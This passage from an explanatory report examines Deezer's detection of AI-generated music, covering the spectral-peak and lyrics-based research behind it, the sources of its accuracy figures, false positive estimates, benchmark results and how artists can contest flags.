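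Another paper classifies songs by their lyrics. Deezer writes on its sales page that its models "analyze audio patterns" and does not mention lyrics, so it is unclear whether the deployed tool uses this method.

The two patent applications of December 2024 add little evidence about which method Deezer uses. Deezer says they cover "two different methods of detecting unique signatures" of synthetic content, but doesn't name the methods. According to the notes to the code, the research on spectral peaks led to both applications, so at least one of them probably covers the peaks. Even if one does, that wouldn't show that Deezer uses the method, since a company can seek a patent on a method it doesn't use.

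### Training on copies of real songs

*AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) explains that many generators work in two stages. One model composes the song as a sequence of compact codes, much as a language model produces text. A decoder then turns the codes into a sound wave. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that developers train together. The encoder compresses a recording into codes, and the decoder rebuilds the recording from them.

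The same decoder produces the sound whether the song is a soul ballad or a techno track, so Afchar and colleagues tried to detect the decoder and ignore the composition.

Deezer could have trained a classifier to separate thousands of human-made songs from thousands of AI-generated ones. This approach risks confounding. If the human-made songs were mostly classical and the AI-generated ones mostly pop and rap, the classifier could get a high score by recognising classical music. File formats can mislead it too. All songs from Riffusion came as MP3 files at 192 kilobits per second, and a classifier might learn to detect that format instead of signs of AI generation.

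The researchers avoided both problems by making their own artificial counterpart to every real song:

1. They took 25,000 tracks in 16 genres from FMA, an open music dataset.
2. They ran every track through nine versions of an encoder and decoder. Six of these were quality settings of Encodec and DAC, two widely used neural codecs (autoencoders for audio). The others were the decoder of a generator called Musika and two settings of an older technique that rebuilds sound from a spectrogram.
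3. They saved each reconstruction at the same bitrate as the original. With the originals, this made a dataset of 250,000 tracks.
4. They used 70% of the songs for training, 10% for validation and 20% for the final test, and kept each song in the same group as its reconstructions.
5. They trained a small neural network on random snippets of 0.8 seconds, half of them original and half reconstructed, to tell which was which.

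The artificial tracks in this dataset are existing recordings whose sound a decoder has rebuilt, not music composed by a generator. A reconstructed folk song has the same tune, singer, words and file format as the original. Because the decoder's processing is the only systematic difference, the network can't rely on musical style and has to detect the traces the decoder leaves.

Detection turned out to be easy. Even basic networks scored above 90%, a result the researchers at first distrusted. The best version used amplitude spectrograms, which show how strong each frequency is from moment to moment, and was 99.8% accurate. Its results for individual decoder settings ranged from 99.3% to 100%, with the lowest for DAC at its highest quality. A version that used the raw sound wave scored 95.2%. The researchers wrote that people can often hear the difference when they play an original and its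 reconstruction one after the other, but that this is much harder without the original.

Because a reconstruction is not a generated song, Afchar and colleagues also tested the network on 50 tracks that MusicGen, a text-to-music model, had created from prompts. The network classified 99.9% of 2,500 snippets correctly. This supports the idea that a decoder leaves the same trace whether its codes come from a real recording or from a prompt. The test reveals little about how the network handles unfamiliar decoders, because MusicGen uses Encodec, which was already in the training data.

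To test how the network handles unfamiliar decoders, the researchers retrained it on one decoder setting at a time and tested it on the others. A network trained on high-quality Encodec also detected Encodec at lower quality. But when the test decoder came from a different family, such as DAC after training on the spectrogram technique, the detection score was almost always near zero. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the network was consistently labelling these reconstructions as real. Afchar and colleagues concluded that it detects the traces it was trained on and labels everything else as real. They also warned against reading its output as the percentage of AI content in a song.

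### Why a decoder leaves peaks in the sound

The experiment with reconstructions showed that decoders leave a trace, but not what the trace is or where it comes from. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal, Kamil Akesbi and Hennequin, offers an explanation. It won the best paper award at ISMIR 2025, a conference on music and computing.

Any sound can be described as a mixture of pure tones, and its spectrum shows how strong each tone is. A low hum appears as a peak at the left of the spectrum, and a whistle as a peak further to the right. Digital audio stores the sound wave as a series of numbers called samples. A sampling rate of 48 kHz means 48,000 samples per second, which can represent frequencies up to half that rate, 24 kHz.

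A decoder starts with far fewer numbers per second than the finished sound wave contains, so it has to stretch them out, which is called upsampling. Many decoders do this with a transposed convolution, also called a deconvolution. This is equivalent to inserting zeros between neighbouring values, then sliding a short filter, whose weights the network learned in training, along the result to blend each value into the gaps around it.

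The peaks come from the zeros. Let x[0], x[1], x[2] and so on be the values before upsampling by a factor L, and let F be the sampling rate afterwards. The layer puts L − 1 zeros after each value, so x[n] moves to position nL. The spectrum of the stretched signal at a frequency f is then:

V(f) = sum over n of x[n] · e^(−2πi · f · nL / F)

Each term compares one value with a wave of frequency f, and the sum measures how much of that wave the signal contains. The zeros contribute nothing, so they don't appear in the formula. If f increases by F/L, the exponent changes by exactly −2πi · n. Since n is a whole number, e^(−2πi · n) equals 1, and every term stays the same. Therefore:

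V(f + F/L) = V(f)

The stretched signal's spectrum repeats every F/L hertz, so any strong peak in the spectrum of the original values reappears at that interval.

The signals inside a neural network usually have a peak at 0 Hz, which represents the signal's average level. Networks commonly add constants to the values in their inner layers, and many also replace negative values with zero. Both operations push the average away from zero. After upsampling by a factor of L to a sampling rate of F, copies of this peak appear at F/L, 2F/L, 3F/L and so on, up to F/2.

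If a layer upsamples by a factor of 8 to reach 48 kHz, F/L is 6 kHz, so the copies fall at 6, 12, 18 and 24 kHz. With the original peak at 0 Hz, that makes five peaks, which matches the number the paper gives for a factor of 8.

An example shows the same result without the formula. If the values before upsampling are all 3, the signal is a flat line with no tone in it. The layer then inserts seven zeros after each 3, which creates a pulse that repeats 6,000 times a second. A regular pulse contains tones at its own rate and at multiples of that rate.

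The filter that follows can weaken the peaks. In the flat-line example, a filter with eight equal weights would fill every gap with a copy of the last value, restore the flat line and cancel all the peaks above 0 Hz. But the filters in these networks are short and can only change the spectrum gradually from one frequency to the next, so they are unlikely to remove every narrow peak. The researchers proved mathematically that inserting zeros copies the spectrum, but they relied on experiments to show that the copies survive the filter and all the later layers of a real decoder.

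Real decoders also upsample several times, and each layer copies the peaks that earlier layers made. Encodec upsamples by factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2, for a total factor of 320. At 48 kHz, the possible peaks are therefore 150 Hz apart. That makes 161 peaks from 0 to 24 kHz, which again matches the paper. A decoder with other factors leaves a different pattern, so the peaks can help identify its design.

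This argument doesn't involve the training music or the learned weights. To test whether they matter, the researchers trained four versions of DAC with the same design. Two were trained on FMA from different random starting points, and the other two were each trained on a different music dataset. The peaks appeared at the same frequencies in all four versions, though their heights differed slightly. So a company can't remove the peaks just by training its generator on more or better music. It would have to change how the generator upsamples, or process the audio afterwards.

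The underlying effect was already known. Image-generation researchers call it the checkerboard artifact, after the grid pattern it leaves in pictures, and others had noticed it in synthetic audio. In the reviews of *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), which ISMIR published, the referees asked for the paper to make clear that its novelty lies in using the effect to detect AI music. Three were enthusiastic, but a fourth wanted to reject the paper, mainly over its presentation, and complained that earlier work already explained some of the findings. One referee also asked whether the analysis applies to generators that produce a spectrogram and then convert it to sound in a separate step.

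Another research team has since reported the same artifacts. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for AI-music detectors, describes how to make them easier to see by calculating the spectrum of the spectrum. This works because evenly spaced peaks are themselves a regular pattern.

### From peaks to a detector

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* also presents a detector that is much simpler than a typical neural network. It averages the spectrum over the whole track. Notes and drum hits change during the track, so they average out to a smooth curve, while the decoder's peaks stay at the same frequencies. The detector then subtracts the smooth curve, leaving only the peaks.

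Next, the detector keeps only the range from 5 to 16 kHz, which leaves out most of the melody and the highest frequencies, where MP3 compression removes information. In the example with a factor of 8, the peaks at 6 and 12 kHz would remain. Finally, a logistic regression multiplies the height at each frequency by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. Frequencies where a known generator leaves peaks get positive weights, so people can check which parts of the spectrum led to a decision.

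This detector recognised 99.87% of the original FMA songs and between 99.68% and 99.97% of their reconstructions, depending on the decoder. The researchers then used SONICS, a public dataset of about 50,000 songs from two real generators, Suno and Udio. The table compares their results with those the SONICS paper reported for its own best detector, SpecTTTra.

| Music | In the training data? | Detector based on peaks | SpecTTTra |
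|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made | Yes | 99.97% | 99% |
| Suno v3.5 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Suno v3 | No | 100% | 96% |
| Suno v2 | No | 99.90% | 78% |
| Udio 130 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Udio 32 | No | 39.83% | 96% |

The peak-based detector and SpecTTTra have similar scores in most rows, which is impressive because the detector has about 10,000 adjustable numbers and SpecTTTra has about 20 million. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison isn't quite fair, because copyright kept the human-made songs of SONICS out of the public dataset and they used FMA songs instead. The human-made and AI-generated songs in this test therefore came from different collections, without the matched pairs that ruled out confounding in the experiment with reconstructions. However, averaging the spectrum and removing the smooth curve should discard most differences in style.

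The results for Suno and Udio also support the theory, but less directly, because both companies keep their designs secret and nobody outside them can check whether the peaks match the upsampling factors. The detector's learned weights show a clear pattern of peaks for Suno. For some other generators the pattern is fuzzy even though detection works well, and the researchers don't explain why. They suspect that the detector failed on Udio 32 because Udio changed its design between the two versions.

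The trace remained in later versions of Suno. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, a joint paper by a Lyon engineering school and Deezer Research, rebuilt the detector and trained it on songs from Suno v5. On unaltered audio, it scored 0.998 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed tracks and false positives. They also developed their own version, which still works when someone changes the speed of a song. Changing the speed moves every peak to a new frequency and defeats the original detector.

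### What the lyrics add

In June 2025, researchers from Deezer and the Johannes Kepler University in Linz proposed a method that doesn't depend on peaks at all. Frohmann, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts*, classify a song by its words. Lyrics don't normally arrive with the files that labels and distributors deliver, so the method has to get them from the recording:

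1. Whisper, a speech recognition model, transcribes the singing. The researchers use the transcript as it is, mistakes included.
2. A language model converts the transcript into a long list of numbers that reflect its meaning, grammar and style.
3. A small neural network uses these numbers to classify the lyrics as human-written or AI-generated.

Only the small network needed training, and 525 songs in nine languages were enough. The researchers tested it on more than 6,700 other songs. The songs with human-written lyrics were the original recordings. For the rest, three language models wrote the lyrics and Suno v3.5 turned them into songs.

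For comparison, Frohmann and colleagues took an audio classifier like the one from the reconstruction experiment and trained it on the same songs. Each score below is the average of the share of AI songs that a method caught and the share of human-made songs that it correctly let through. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Test songs | Audio classifier | Lyrics method |
|---|---|---|
| Suno songs, as in training | 97.4% | 90.7% |
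| Udio songs, with only Suno in training | 56.9% | 85.9% |
| Lyrics by a language model not in training | 95.3% | 81.6% |

The audio classifier outperforms the lyrics method on generators it was trained on but is nearly useless on others. The lyrics method's performance drops less when the generator changes, because the same words sung by Suno or Udio produce a similar transcript, but it is weaker on lyrics from a language model that wasn't in its training data. Because the two methods fail under different conditions, the researchers proposed lyrics as an additional cue and suggested combining them with audio in future work.

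Transcription errors had a limited effect, since a similar classifier given perfect lyrics scored 94.3%, less than four points higher. Results varied by language, from 96.5% for French to 77.0% for Japanese. The method detected none of the AI-generated songs in Italian jazz or Turkish folk, which the researchers attributed to a shortage of examples.

Lyrics also aren't enough to tell whether a track is fully AI-generated in Deezer's sense. Instrumental music has no lyrics, and a song that Suno makes from someone's own lyrics counts as fully AI-generated even though a human wrote the words. A band could also record lyrics written by a chatbot, though Frohmann and colleagues considered this unlikely because few people would pay for a professional recording of words they don't value much. Their dataset didn't include human lyrics with AI-generated music or AI-generated lyrics with human music,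 so the scores don't show how the method would handle either.

*Double Entendre* (2025) describes a later version that combines the transcript with features of the singing voice taken directly from the audio. This version outperformed detectors that use lyrics alone and was more robust to altered audio.

### Which generators can the tool detect?

Deezer makes three claims about the tool's coverage, and the published research supports some of them better than others.

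Wendel wrote in October 2026 that the tool detects music from "the most prolific generative models, such as Suno, Udio" and Riffusion. In its statement about the January 2025 launch, Deezer named Suno and Udio. The claim about Suno and Udio is believable because even the simple published detector recognised nearly all songs from the versions it was trained on. The papers on peaks and lyrics report no results for Riffusion's current songs. The reconstruction experiment included the technique behind the first version of Riffusion, but the company has replaced that version with a closed one.

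A generator's name also covers many versions. The detector that caught every song from Udio 130 missed about 60% of those from Udio 32, so whether a tool can detect Udio depends on which versions it has been updated to recognize. Dataconomy wrote that Deezer's tool identifies "every AI-generated track" from the major models, but Deezer claims only that it can detect music from these models, which leaves room for missed tracks.

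The second claim, that Deezer can extend its detector to practically any similar generator if it has relevant examples, is well supported. In the experiment with reconstructions, Afchar and colleagues found that some further training on a new decoder reliably restored high accuracy. Dugelay and colleagues used 5,000 songs from each generator and, once they had calculated the spectra, trained their detector in less than five minutes on an ordinary graphics card. Anyone can produce songs with a public generator such as Suno, so Deezer shouldn't have much trouble getting examples. Examples from a fraudster's private generator would be harder to get, because Deezer might have to find that person's tracks in its catalogue first.

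When a company releases a new design, the first songs made with it may reach Deezer before the tool can recognise them. Afchar and colleagues compared the work to maintaining antivirus software, which needs regular updates against new threats.

Deezer says it has made "significant progress" towards detecting AI music "without a specific dataset to train on". If so, its tool could sometimes catch songs from a generator it wasn't trained on. The company gives no figures for this, and its researchers' papers are mostly discouraging. Dugelay and colleagues wrote that their detector doesn't generalise to other generators and that other leading detectors have the same limitation, because each generator design leaves its own peaks. In their tests, SpecTTTra scored 0.965 out of 1 on Suno v3.5, which was in its training data, and only 0.360 on Suno v5, which wasn't.

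More encouragingly, the detector based on peaks recognised two older versions of Suno that were not in its training data, presumably because they share a design with the newer one. The lyrics method carried over from Suno to Udio fairly well. The unpublished layers of Deezer's tool may do better than either, and "significant progress" is a modest claim that doesn't imply reliable detection. Still, the evidence that detectors can recognise completely new generators is much weaker than the evidence that they can learn to recognise new ones from examples.

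### Where does the figure of 99.8% come from?

Deezer's accuracy is often given as 99.8%. The number appears in two places and describes two different systems.

The 99.8% figure is a laboratory result from Afchar and colleagues' experiment with reconstructions. In January 2026, when Deezer began licensing the detection tool, it presented the same number as the product's accuracy. According to Dataconomy, a spokesperson gave the figure to TechCrunch. SoundGuys also quoted Deezer as claiming that the tool "has an accuracy of 99.8%".

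| | Laboratory result | Product claim |
|---|---|---|
| System | A small network that uses amplitude spectrograms | The tool that Deezer runs and licenses |
| Human-made music in the test | Songs from FMA | Not stated |
| Artificial music in the test | Reconstructions from nine decoder settings | AI-generated music, with no test set named |
| Balance | Real and artificial music count equally | Not stated |

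The laboratory figure isn't evidence of how well the product works. It comes from a network that Deezer doesn't use, tested on artificial copies of human-made songs rather than the output of Suno or Udio. Deezer may have tested the deployed tool separately and got the same number, which wouldn't be surprising, because most of the published scores lie between 99% and 100%. Somebody may also have taken the number from the paper and applied it to the product. The press reports don't show which happened.

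Deezer has since used other figures. In June 2026, mxdwn, citing the music magazine NME, reported that the company described its playlist checker as more than 99% accurate. On its sales page, Deezer claims a false positive rate below 0.01%. That rate counts human-made tracks wrongly flagged as AI-generated, but not AI-generated tracks that the tool misses. Accuracy counts both kinds of error, so a tool that is 99.8% accurate makes two mistakes in a test of 1,000 tracks, which could be of either kind.

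## How often could the filter be wrong?

Deezer's detection tool can flag a human-made track (a false positive) or let an AI-generated one through (a missed track). Each mistake has its own rate:

false positive rate = human-made tracks flagged ÷ all human-made tracks

miss rate = AI-generated tracks not flagged ÷ all AI-generated tracks

A musician whose track is wrongly flagged as AI loses recommendations and search results, and with them plays and royalties. Fans who see the AI notice may also think the record is a fake. An AI track that the filter misses mostly affects listeners who asked to avoid AI music and get some anyway.

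Dugelay and colleagues consider false positives the more serious risk because these errors can cause "irreparable financial and reputational harm". They advise treating a detector's score as one signal among several and keeping a person involved in the decision. Deezer flags tens of thousands of tracks a day, so its staff can't listen to them all, but they could review borderline and disputed ones.

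A detector gives each track a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which a track counts as AI-generated. With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer tracks by human musicians but usually misses more AI-generated ones.

### What Deezer's figures imply

Deezer's figures for April 2026 imply that it flagged almost 75,000 tracks a day as AI-generated and left about 95,000 unflagged. If the false positive rate were 0.2%, the tool would mislabel about 190 human-made tracks a day, or nearly 70,000 a year.

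The 0.2% is hypothetical and doesn't follow from the advertised accuracy of 99.8%, which covers both kinds of mistake. Across all 170,000 tracks, that accuracy would mean 340 mistakes. The false positive rate could then be anywhere from zero, if all the mistakes were missed AI tracks, to about 0.36%, if they were all human-made tracks flagged as AI.

Deezer appears to have published only one false positive rate, "below 0.01%", on its sales page. At that rate, the tool would mislabel fewer than ten human-made tracks a day, or at most about 3,500 a year. Deezer doesn't say which music it tested or how.

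When the playlist checker came out, Marcus Schmahl of the music technology site Gearnews wrote that the system misses two in every thousand AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in ten thousand genuine recordings, but he named no source. If he is right, the 99.8% is the share of AI tracks that the tool catches, which fits the claim in Deezer's June release that it "detects 100% AI-generated music with 99.8% accuracy". The tool would then miss about 150 AI tracks a day, and Deezer would have chosen a threshold that strongly favours musicians.

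The table applies several false positive rates to the same 95,000 tracks. It counts every track as human-made, although some are AI tracks that the tool missed.

| False positive rate | Where the rate comes from | Human-made tracks flagged per day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | Deezer's claim for its product | Fewer than 10 |
| 0.03–0.13% | Tests of the published peak-based detector by Deezer's researchers | About 30–120 |
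| 0.2% | Hypothetical | 190 |
| 2.0% | A retrained copy of that detector in *MUSEBENCH* | 1,900 |

Deezer's claim is hard to judge without a test set, because establishing such a low rate takes a large test. A detector would have to check about 30,000 human-made tracks without a single false positive before anyone could be 95% confident that its false positive rate was below 0.01%. The 5,000 human-made songs in the final test of the reconstruction experiment would be too few. Deezer could easily run a large enough test, since its catalogue contains millions of recordings older than Suno and Udio, and any flag on those would be an obvious mistake. But testing old recordings would reveal little about how the tool handles current production methods.

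Listeners would barely notice even 190 false positives a day, about one in 400 flagged tracks. Musicians with large catalogues run a higher risk. If mistakes were random, someone with 100 tracks would have a 1% chance of at least one false flag at a false positive rate of 0.01%, and an 18% chance at 0.2%. This would matter a great deal if Deezer hid an artist because of a single flagged track. But mistakes probably cluster, because a way of recording or mixing that causes one false flag may cause another on the musician's next song.

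### Unfamiliar generators and unfamiliar human music

None of the 2026 studies discussed here tested Deezer's deployed tool. *MUSEBENCH* comes closest, because its 11 detectors include a retrained copy of the peak-based method that Deezer's researchers published. According to a footnote, Deezer has deployed this method, but its researchers describe it as only one component of the production tool.

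The benchmark contains 361,166 tracks, including music from ten generators and 19,903 human-made tracks. For most of the generators, the researchers used descriptions of the human-made tracks as prompts, so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising genre alone. When trained on all ten generators and tested on ten-second excerpts, the copy of Deezer's method flagged 2.0% of human-made tracks and missed 2.8% of AI-generated ones. In a test with eight of the generators and 30-second excerpts, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.2%. Deezer receives whole tracks, so the results for longer excerpts are probably a better guide.

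The researchers then left one generator at a time out of the training data. The copy of Deezer's method still missed only 1.7% of songs from Suno, but it missed 61% of Udio's, 93% of Stable Audio Open's and 97% of those from both Riffusion and Google's Lyria RealTime. The theory of spectral peaks predicts failures like these, because a decoder with a different design leaves peaks at different frequencies. The Riffusion songs came from its open 2022 model, so that result is weak evidence about the company's current service.

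Some neural networks did much better on unseen generators. The researchers also tested all nine open detectors on unfamiliar human music, using 8,672 tracks that musicians had uploaded before 2010 to the Free Music Archive, the source of the FMA dataset. The table shows four of them. ResNet18 is a network designed for images and applied here to spectrograms, and AST is a transformer for audio.

| Detector | Highest miss rate for an unseen generator | Human-made tracks flagged, music similar to training | Human-made tracks flagged, pre-2010 archive |
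|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Deezer's published method | 97.3% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| ResNet18 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| AST | 7.4% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| SpecTTTra | 51.8% | 0.6% | 60.3% |

ResNet18's results look almost perfect except on the older recordings, most of which it flags as AI-generated. It may have learned what the human-made music in its training data sounded like and treated much of the rest as AI-generated. A streaming service couldn't use such a detector. The copy of Deezer's method tends to make the opposite error, classifying unfamiliar music as human-made, which the researchers attribute to a cautious decision boundary. That error is safer for a filter that hides artists because fewer musicians would disappear from search, although music from a new generator would get through until Deezer updated the tool.

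The 5.6% is still far above Deezer's advertised rate and about forty times the 0.13% that Deezer's researchers measured with songs from the same archive. They had trained their detector on music from that archive, while the benchmark's copy was trained on other collections and received only ten seconds of each track. The false positive rate therefore depends heavily on whether the training data resembles the music the detector classifies. Deezer can train on its own catalogue, which should help, but styles that are rare there could have a higher rate than average.

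The benchmark also included two commercial products. Ircam Amplify wrongly flagged 9.0% of human-made tracks and missed 28.9% of AI-generated ones. The figures for Resemble AI, which is better known for detecting fake speech, were 70.8% and 35.3%. These results don't transfer to Deezer's product, but they are a reason to have it tested independently.

Han, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Artifacts*, examined how well detectors work as generators improve. They trained detectors on SONICS, whose AI songs come from older versions of Suno and Udio, and built a benchmark, MUSIC8K. Its main part has 5,543 songs from eight recent generators, including Suno v5 and v5.5. They reported F1, a score that falls when a detector misses AI songs or flags human-made ones. The last row shows results for their own detector, Sofia.

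| Detector | F1 on SONICS | F1 on recent generators |
|---|---|---|
| SpecTTTra | 97.0% | 64.6% |
| CLAM, the best earlier detector | 99.3% | 78.7% |
| Sofia | 97.4% | 97.2% |

Sofia uses five pretrained audio models to describe a song's vocals, audio effects and overall musical structure. A small network weights each description differently for each song. This weighting accounts for much of the improvement, since joining the same descriptions without it gave an F1 of only 88.1% on the recent generators.

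Even Sofia did better on some versions of Suno than others, recognising 97.3% of songs from v5.5 but only 83.2% of those from v5. After Han and colleagues gave it 50 examples from v5, its F1 score for that version rose from 80.2% to 98.6%. This supports Deezer's claim that it can extend its detection to a new generator once it has examples. However, Han and colleagues didn't test Deezer's method, and you can't tell from an F1 score alone how many human-made songs Sofia flagged.

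In *Echoes*, Pascu, Oneata and colleagues (2026) tested whether better training data would help. Their dataset is smaller, with 4,468 tracks from 12 generators, all modelled on 300 human-made songs in the same styles. They used one simple detector, which fed the output of a pretrained speech model into a logistic regression. They measured its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false positives and missed tracks are equally common.

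The equal error rate averaged 15.1% for generators in the training data and 22.3% for generators left out of it. No streaming service would choose a threshold at which 15% of human-made excerpts counted as AI, so these figures are useful only for comparing conditions. Suno's rate rose by just three percentage points when it was left out, probably because the dataset also includes Brev, a generator whose output closely resembles Suno's. Mubert's rate rose from 21.7% to 33.2%.

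Detectors trained on three older datasets had equal error rates of 31% to 42% on Echoes. Detectors trained on Echoes averaged 21.1% on the older datasets, the lowest average of the four training sets, though the next lowest was 23.1%. Pascu and colleagues attribute this result to the variety of generators in Echoes and the close match between its human-made and AI-generated songs. Their experiments also didn't include Deezer's method, but the results suggest that unseen generators are a problem for detectors in general, not just those based on peaks.

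### Altered AI tracks and edited human recordings

Altering a finished song can make a detector miss an AI track by removing the traces it looks for, or mistake a human recording for AI by adding similar traces.

Dugelay and colleagues studied a common alteration that moves every spectral peak by the same factor. It cut the original peak-based detector's F1 score on Suno v5 from 0.998 to 0.008, so the detector caught almost none of the altered AI songs.

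The new detector uses a logarithmic frequency scale. If altering a song multiplies its frequencies by a factor α, a peak at frequency f moves from log f to log f + log α on that scale. Every peak shifts by the same distance, so the pattern keeps its shape. The detector slides a learned pattern of peaks along the spectrum and uses the best match as its score. The position of the match also shows how much someone has altered the song.

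This design reached an F1 score of 0.732 on altered songs after training only on unaltered ones, and 0.986 when the training data included both altered songs and human-made music. Even with altered songs added to its training data, the original detector scored only 0.675 on altered songs, and its score on unaltered ones dropped from 0.998 to 0.885.

Training the new detector on altered songs makes it more robust, but may also make it wrongly flag more musicians' work. On unaltered audio, 99.9% of the tracks it flagged were AI-generated when it had trained on unaltered songs, and 99.5% when it had trained on altered ones. If the test contained equal numbers of AI-generated and human-made songs, as the full dataset did, the false positive rate rose from roughly 0.1% to 0.5%. With 95,000 human-made tracks a day, false positives would rise from about 100 a day to almost 500. A higher threshold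 could reduce that number, but the detector would miss more AI-generated tracks.

A related alteration also cut the new detector's F1 on Suno v5 to 0.279. The detector still generally gave AI songs higher scores than human-made ones, so a different threshold might recover much of the loss. The researchers did not test several other common changes, including compression.

*MUSEBENCH* covers a wider range of alterations, eight in all, from ordinary file conversion to deliberate interference. The copy of Deezer's method missed 5% to 26% of AI tracks under seven of them and 94% under the eighth. The five best networks missed only 4% to 20% under the eighth, so other signs of AI generation survive when the peaks move.

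These two studies are the most relevant to Deezer because they test a method that its tool uses in some form. They can't show how often the complete tool fails, since its unpublished layers may catch songs that the peak-based method misses. Researchers at Deezer helped design the more robust detector, so the company knows about the weakness, but it hasn't announced whether it has adopted that detector.

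Sofia, which relies less on any single trace, also became less accurate on altered songs, falling from 95.4% to between 83.1% and 94.1% depending on the alteration, while CLAM scored between 61.5% and 81.2%.

The more worrying question for human musicians is how a detector classifies remixes, remasters and other edited recordings. Most tests use clean originals as their human-made music. Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026) used edited versions instead in *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*. A hard negative is an example that is easily mistaken for what a detector is looking for.

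Researchers collected 933 YouTube videos based on 95 songs, with equal numbers of AI-generated, edited and original versions. They then trained a detector, built on a pretrained audio transformer, to tell the AI versions from the edited ones. They kept all versions of a song in the same part of the data so that the detector couldn't rely on recognizing the tune.

In the final test, the detector mistook 28% of edited ten-second clips for AI and missed 16% of AI-generated clips. It was somewhat more accurate on whole videos, which the researchers counted as AI-generated only if at least a third of their clips scored 0.6 or higher for AI. Balanced accuracy for videos, the average of the success rates for the two classes, was 81.1%. An earlier network pretrained on images reached only 60.1%, so pretraining on audio made a large difference.

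The 28% is not a forecast for Deezer. Moroşanu and colleagues tested fewer than 100 videos, and they acknowledged that some of the "edited" uploads may have involved AI tools. They also didn't test a peak-based detector. Ordinary editing seems unlikely to create the regular pattern of peaks that a decoder leaves, so edited recordings may be less likely to confuse Deezer's method. But Deezer hasn't said whether the test behind its "below 0.01%" figure included edited recordings, and a test on clean studio recordings could understate the error rate.

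### Can an artist contest a flag?

There seems to be no public, confirmed case of Deezer flagging a wholly human-made recording. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because a musician whose song drops out of Flow may see only that fewer people are playing it, and a small act may have too few fans for anyone to notice the tag. Even Deezer's claimed false-positive rate would allow thousands of wrongly flagged tracks a year.

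Most of the public complaints dispute what should count as AI-generated rather than report clear detection errors. In the forum thread started by Jaime.Deezer, one user objected that Deezer had flagged songs with lyrics the user had written. Another had given a generator a copyrighted song of their own, asked for a cover version, and then added harmonies by hand. Both admitted that a generator had produced much of the sound. Deezer did not answer either of them in the thread.

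Hellthoven, a Brazilian musician who specialises in Tuvan throat singing, had a more ambiguous complaint. Hellthoven records all vocals without effects and uses AI models only for technical processing and mastering, but a distributor automatically flagged the albums as AI-generated. The musician reported losing access to Bandcamp and to some of YouTube's tools for earning money. This isn't a proven false positive on Deezer, because the distributor applied the flag and nobody outside the dispute has examined the recordings.

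Deezer's reply in this case, which Hellthoven quoted on the forum, was that questions about labelling "should be directed to your distributor", which could then contact Deezer for additional support. Artists can therefore raise a dispute through their distributor, and Deezer reportedly also accepts appeals against false flags. Its announcements of the tag and the toggle don't explain what evidence an artist needs, who reviews it or how long a decision takes.

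The indirect route works only if the distributor is willing to take up the case. The one Hellthoven approached replied that streaming services make the final decision. Others have a procedure for complaints about their own checks. Ditto Music's *My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?* asks for two kinds of evidence:

- signs of an established artist, such as old social media accounts, concert videos and press coverage
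- proof of how the artist made the music, such as project files from recording software

Project files are the better evidence, because a well-known singer can release an AI-generated track and a beginner who has never played a concert can record a genuine one. But a musician who deletes the files after finishing a song would have little to send. The detector could supply evidence too. If it relies on peaks, Deezer could show the artist which frequencies led to the flag and which generator's pattern they match. Dugelay and colleagues give this kind of recourse as a reason for keeping detectors interpretable.

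Artists also have to know that their music has been flagged before they can contest it. Spotify promises to notify anyone it labels as an AI Persona and offers an appeal, according to Michigan Public and Fortune (2026). Deezer doesn't appear to have promised to notify artists. A musician can look for the AI tag on an album page, but a missing tag doesn't prove that Deezer is still recommending the songs.

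## What happens to songs made only partly with AI?

Songs made only partly with AI should stay in search results when listeners use the toggle. Lanternier told Reuters in November that it will not apply to these tracks and that they remain harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026). This exemption may therefore reflect the limits of the detection tool as well as Deezer's view of what is fair.

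Deezer's two definitions, which contrast music made "entirely" through a generator with a wider "human creative process", set no minimum amount of human work.

### Four borderline songs

If a singer records her own voice over an instrumental from Suno, the song is AI-assisted, not entirely AI-generated, so the toggle should not hide it. Deezer hasn't said whether any human performance is enough. A lead vocal is a substantial contribution, but a song with only one spoken line over four minutes of generated music would also not be entirely AI-generated.

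A generated voice singing human-written music is harder to classify because it depends on who plays the music. If a band records its own song and adds a generated singer, the track is AI-assisted. If a songwriter gives a melody to a generator that performs everything, the whole recording is AI-generated, although the composition isn't. Lanternier's phrase in the toggle announcement, "human creators and creations", could cover the songwriter in both cases. Deezer also hasn't explained how it would treat a voice that imitates a real singer. iMusician mentions that Deezer's detection work extends to deepfake voices, but doesn't say what would happen to songs that use them.

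When someone gives their own lyrics to a generator, Deezer probably counts the song as fully AI-generated, since the model produces all the sound. The forum user who complained about flags on songs with self-written lyrics seems to have run into this rule. Still, a lyricist who spent weeks on the words could reasonably claim to have led a "human creative process". *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, a paper by Deezer researchers (Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal et al., 2026), limits hybrid music to recordings that combine human-made and generated audio, which excludes generated recordings with human lyrics, but this definition is for one experiment and is not company policy.

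A human recording mixed with AI tools is the easiest of these songs to classify. Digimuziek concluded that the filter won't cover a producer who uses AI as a tool. But some tools change a recording much more than others. A mastering program that chooses volume and equaliser settings barely changes the structure of the sound. A restoration program might rebuild the entire recording with a neural decoder, which could leave the same spectral peaks as a generator even though people played every note. When Hellthoven asked about AI used only for processing, iMusician's employee replied that a service's tag depends on whether "the amount of AI" is high enough, but Deezer hasn't published what that amount is.

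ARIA, which runs Australia's music charts, has a more specific rule. It classifies a track as AI-generated if AI produced the primary portion of its creative elements, such as the lead vocal or a key instrumental performance. A track counts as AI-assisted only if humans performed the lead vocal and primary instruments.

| Song | Under Deezer's wording | Under ARIA's definitions |
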